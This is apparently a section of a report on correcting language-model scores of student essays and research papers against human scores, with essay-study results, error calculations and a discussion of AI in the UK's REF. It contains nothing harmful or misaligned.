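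Anyone with a large set of human scores can test directly how many are needed for a correction. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Equating With Randomly Equivalent Groups* did this for exams. It drew 1,000 samples at each of four sizes (50, 100, 200 and 400 test takers) and compared the equating results with those from the full group of at least 9,000.

When human reading time is limited, scoring more articles once is better than scoring fewer articles twice. For example, if the 0.7 includes 0.5 of disagreement between reviewers, the standard error of the offset is 0.07 with 100 articles read once and 0.085 with 50 articles read twice.

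### A test on 1,000 school essays

Rangel and Davalos ran the most detailed recent test of calibration set size, using 1,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 10. Human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6. Eighteen downloadable models scored all the essays, and four Claude models scored the first 50. Every model had the same scoring guide and prompt.

Twelve of the 18 downloadable models scored the essays lower on average than the human raters did, so the models did not generally score too high. The offsets ranged from −0.49 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The smaller DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, had an offset of −0.04.

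All 18 models compressed their scores. The typical model's scores spread only 62% as widely as the human scores, and 97% of all the models' scores were a 2, 3 or 4. The typical model gave a matching score to only 3% of the 72 essays that humans had scored 5 or 6. Larger or newer models were not reliably better. For example, GLM-5.3 had a kappa of 0.50, lower than GLM-5.2's 0.60.

The models' scores were also less closely related to essay length than the human raters' scores were. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with word count, compared with 0.42 for the typical model. That model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

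Rangel and Davalos corrected the scores with cut-points, which are boundaries that divide a continuous score into grades. Their best version works as follows:

1. Choose the three models that agree best with the human scores in the calibration set, and average their scores for each essay.
2. Use regression to predict the human score from that average and the natural logarithm of the number of words. One calibration set of 100 essays gave: combined score = −6.91 + 0.57 × average model score + 1.39 × ln(words).
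3. Place five cut-points so that each grade gets the same share of the calibration essays as the human raters gave it. If 8% of the essays have a human score of 1, the first cut-point goes just above the lowest 8% of combined scores.
4. Move the cut-points one at a time to wherever they give the highest kappa on the calibration set. In this case they ended at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03.
5. Grade a new essay by counting the cut-points below its combined score and adding 1.

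For a 610-word essay that all three models scored 3, the combined score is −6.91 + 0.57 × 3 + 1.39 × 6.41 = 3.71. This is above three cut-points, so the essay gets a 4. The human raters gave it a 5.

If a 300-word essay and a 200-word essay got the same three scores from the models, this correction would give the longer essay a 3 and the shorter one a 2. It can therefore change the ranking, unlike cut-points based only on the models' scores.

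The researchers repeated the procedure with 40 random calibration sets of each size and tested it on the remaining essays. The table shows the average kappa. For comparison, the kappa between human raters was 0.745.

| Method | 25 scored essays | 100 scored essays | 400 scored essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, uncorrected | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best single model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
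| Three models with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Essay length alone | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three models and essay length | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

With fewer than 400 scored essays, cut-points made the best single model worse, partly because of overfitting and partly because the model gave only whole-number scores, which left few places to put the boundaries. Averaging three models produced scores between the whole numbers, and cut-points then helped more. The uncorrected results also improved with more scored essays, probably because 25 essays are too few to identify the best model.

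Essay length alone predicted human scores better than every method that used only the models' scores, and combining length with three models' scores worked better still. With 100 scored essays, the combination gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that humans had scored that high, compared with 9% for the best uncorrected model. Errors of two or more points fell from 7% of the essays to 3%.

But a high kappa only means that the corrected grades resemble the human ones. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models which give less weight to length may follow the scoring guide more closely, in which case the correction copies the human graders' habit of giving length more weight. They advise against using length to grade students when the result has serious consequences, and recommend reporting how well length alone predicts the human scores, to show how much a model adds.

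The correction mostly worked for new essay questions. When fitted on six questions and tested on the seventh, it reached an average kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the best uncorrected model. It did worse than the uncorrected model on a question about car-free cities (0.63 compared with 0.70), which had the longest essays, because length and score were related differently there than in the other essays. Each calibration set in this test contained at least 700 essays, so the results don't show that a correction fitted on 100 essays would transfer as well.

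For research papers, the most useful finding is that a few dozen local human scores can improve grades more than a larger model does. The level of agreement, a kappa of 0.758, is unlikely to carry over. If two ICLR reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.2, even a perfect judge of quality would correlate at only 0.45 with one reviewer's ratings. Length would probably help less too, since longer abstracts go with higher scores in some fields and lower scores in others.

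The results for the newest models are also uncertain. Without any correction, Claude Fable 5.1 had a kappa of 0.748 on its 50 essays, about the same as human raters, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

### When to refit a correction

Morandi sets out two conditions for using a correction on new work. The calibration items must come from the same mix of work as the new items, and neither the model nor the human standard may have changed since calibration. A department that fitted a correction on its ten best articles and then applied it to all its articles would break the first condition.

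A correction fitted to one model may not work for its successor. On the same essays with the same prompt, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.14 points too low on average and its successor, M3, scored 0.43 points too low. Adding 0.14 would have corrected M2.7's average but left M3's 0.29 points too low. Checking a new model's average offset isn't enough, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 had almost the same offset but very different kappas.

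Users can't always keep using the old model. Seven of the 18 models disappeared from the hosting service before Rangel and Davalos could measure what they cost to run. Downloading a copy of the model avoids this problem.

Refitting takes little work when only the model or the prompt has changed, because the old human scores are still valid. We can score the same calibration articles again with the new setup and fit a new line. Other changes require new human scores.

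| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model, the prompt or the amount of text it reads | Score the old calibration articles again and refit |
| The field or the venue | Collect human scores for a sample of the new work |
| The human scale or standard | Have experts score a sample by the new standard |
| The way authors write | Collect human scores for recent articles |

The next REF will change the standard that human reviewers apply. REF 2029 (2026) announced in November that all four main panels had agreed shared criteria and quality definitions for the first time. A correction fitted to the 2021 results may therefore predict the 2029 results badly, especially in fields whose definitions have changed most. It can't be refitted to official 2029 scores until the panels have produced them.

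In a new field, we need to check the ranking as well as the scale. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a model on two areas of biology to estimate the probability that a hypothesis was true, then tested it on a third. The probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but the model lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses by how likely they were to be true. The same could happen with research scores, so a correct average in a new field wouldn't prove that the model ranks better articles higher.

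Authors may also start tailoring their papers to the models that score them. Thelwall (2025), in *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation*, expects some to ask a language model how to get a higher score, which might lead them to exaggerate their findings. He doubts that this would work well, because human reviewers might reject the exaggerated claims and a text that scores well with one model may not score well with the next. He thinks the main harm would be the time authors waste.

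Thelwall did not test this, and the experiments with confident and cautious wording suggest that some models are easy to influence. A correction that uses length would be even easier to exploit. In Rangel and Davalos's formula, doubling the length of an essay adds 0.96 points (1.39 × ln(2)), even if the extra words don't improve the essay.

### The error in a single corrected score

Even a correction that holds for new work leaves a large error in each score. Suppose an article has a corrected score of 3.4 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6. The chance that its reference score is 3.5 or more is about 43%, because 3.5 is only 0.17 standard deviations above 3.4.

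| Corrected score | Chance of a reference score of 3.5 or more |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 12% |
| 3.1 | 25% |
| 3.4 | 43% |
| 3.7 | 63% |
| 4.0 | 80% |

We would need a corrected score of 4.27, which is above the top of the scale, to be 90% sure that an article would get at least 3.5. The bell curve is only approximate near the top, but a correction with this accuracy still can't identify individual 4* articles with confidence. It is better at ruling them out, since an article with a corrected score of 2.7 has only about a 9% chance of getting at least 3.5.

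Comparisons between two articles are also uncertain. If one article's corrected score is 0.3 higher than the other's, there is only about a 64% chance that its reference score is also higher.

Part of this error comes from the human scores, which might have been different if other experts had read the article. The model's error in judging quality may therefore be smaller than 0.6, but a university that wants to predict what a particular panel will award has to allow for the full 0.6.

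The chances are more useful than the corrected scores for counting good articles. If 100 articles all had a corrected score of 3.4, counting those at 3.5 or above would give zero, although we should expect about 43 good ones. Adding up the articles' chances gives the right total on average, but doesn't identify which articles are good.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Average scores are more accurate than single scores because random errors partly cancel out. If a single score has a random error of 0.6 and the errors are independent, the average score of 100 articles has a random error of 0.6 / √100 = 0.06.

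Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the articles share. If the model overrates a department's kind of research by 0.2, the department's average will be 0.2 too high however many articles it has. The typical error of an average is:

√(random error² / number of articles + shared bias²)

| Articles in the average | Random error | Typical error with a shared bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
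| 25 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Any error in the correction is also shared by all the scores. If we estimated the offset from 50 articles with a standard error of 0.10, every corrected score is off by the same unknown amount. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about testing AI systems. A language model can score an almost unlimited number of items at little cost, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited size of the calibration set.

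This limits how much a model adds to the human scores we already have. Suppose we want to know the average quality of 10,000 articles, and experts have scored a random 50 of them. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.75, their average has a standard error of 0.106. If we also score all 10,000 with a model whose scores correlate at 0.6 with the experts', and correct those scores by regression, the standard error falls to about 0.085. We could get the same improvement by having experts score another 28 articles.

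If two departments' scores are off by the same amount, the error cancels out when we compare their averages. With 100 articles from each department, the difference between the averages has a random error of only 0.085, so a true difference of 0.2 would usually be visible. But if one department does laboratory research and the other does interviews, the model may score one too high relative to the other.

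Regression creates another shared error by making departments look too similar. In the invented example with a correlation of 0.6, the model's raw scores rise by only 0.2 for each extra star of quality, so a department whose articles are half a star better than average would have raw scores 0.1 higher. Multiplying that difference by the regression slope of 1.8 would make the department seem only 0.18 stars better.

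Averaging more articles wouldn't help, because the correction underrates a strong department's work as a whole. A line fitted to departments' average scores would spread the scores further apart and avoid this problem. The REF publishes the data needed to fit this line, but many fields have too few departments to estimate it precisely.

Thelwall suggests using only average scores in evaluations, so that a new model version's changes to individual articles' scores matter less. This works if some scores rise and others fall, but not if the new version scores everything lower, as MiniMax-M3 did.

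### From checking experts to replacing them

The least risky use of corrected scores is to check experts' scores afterwards. An assessor could reread any article whose corrected score is far from the panel's. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.6, it will be more than 1.2 for about 5% of articles. The REF scores over 100,000 journal articles, so assessors would have to reread roughly 4,500 of them. For many of these, the model's score would be wrong.

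Some funders, such as La Caixa, already use models to flag weak proposals for humans to check. Thelwall reports that in one such funder's experiments, the models identified weak proposals better than chance, but not reliably enough to reject any without a human decision. Even when a human decides, a good proposal that the model wrongly flags faces an additional chance of rejection.

Rangel and Davalos propose giving models a larger role in schools. A model would grade all the essays, teachers would score a few dozen for each question to fit the correction, and a human would review any very high or very low grades. For research papers, reviewing only the extremes would miss most of the doubtful cases. In the example above, if an article's corrected score is between 3.0 and 4.0, we can't be even 80% sure which side of 3.5 it belongs on.

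Thelwall (2025) considers whether language models could replace citation counts rather than experts. He argues that in most fields, the models' scores agree with expert judgements better than citation counts do. REF panels in economics and some health and physical sciences already make minor use of citation data, and he thinks corrected model scores could have a similar role in more fields.

Thelwall is much more cautious about decisions on individual academics, such as appointments and promotions. He says language models are "more of a threat than a benefit" for these decisions until a system exists that puts their scores on a meaningful scale. The large errors in single scores support his caution, and even a perfectly fitted scale would not remove them. He also warns that one model might rate 20 of an author's papers as excellent, while next year's model might rate only five that highly.

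Thelwall bases much of his argument on the Leiden Manifesto, ten principles for the responsible use of research metrics. The first is that numbers should support expert assessment, and he applies this to language models as well. Current models fail two of the other principles, because their workings are opaque and the people being evaluated can't fully check the data behind a score. He points out that peer review is opaque too. But someone who appeals against a panel's judgement can at least ask an expert to explain it, while a model's explanation may have little to do with how it arrived at the score.

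The Agents4Science conference came closer to replacing human reviewers, since models alone rated 174 of its 253 papers. The three models' average scores differed so widely that choosing different models could have changed the shortlist for the human experts.

Rules on AI in peer review are often stricter than these proposals. Thelwall reports in his study of the 51 articles that by 2024 the publisher Elsevier had told reviewers and editors not to use language models. Such rules are hard to enforce because a busy reviewer can submit a plausible machine-written report.

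REF 2029 still describes the assessment as "a process of expert review", and its results help decide how the UK distributes about £2 billion of research funding a year. Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the bodies that run it, said in December 2026 that the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI because so much money is at stake (Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026)). She said even the round after 2029 would not adopt anything radically different without testing it first, and she expected making AI tools socially acceptable to be a large challenge.

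That later round may still look quite different. *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Research England's incoming head, Christopher Smith, wants to leave the 2029 rules settled but considers planning for future research evaluation a "critical priority". Testing corrected scores properly would require experts' scores for individual articles, which the REF destroyed after the 2021 round.
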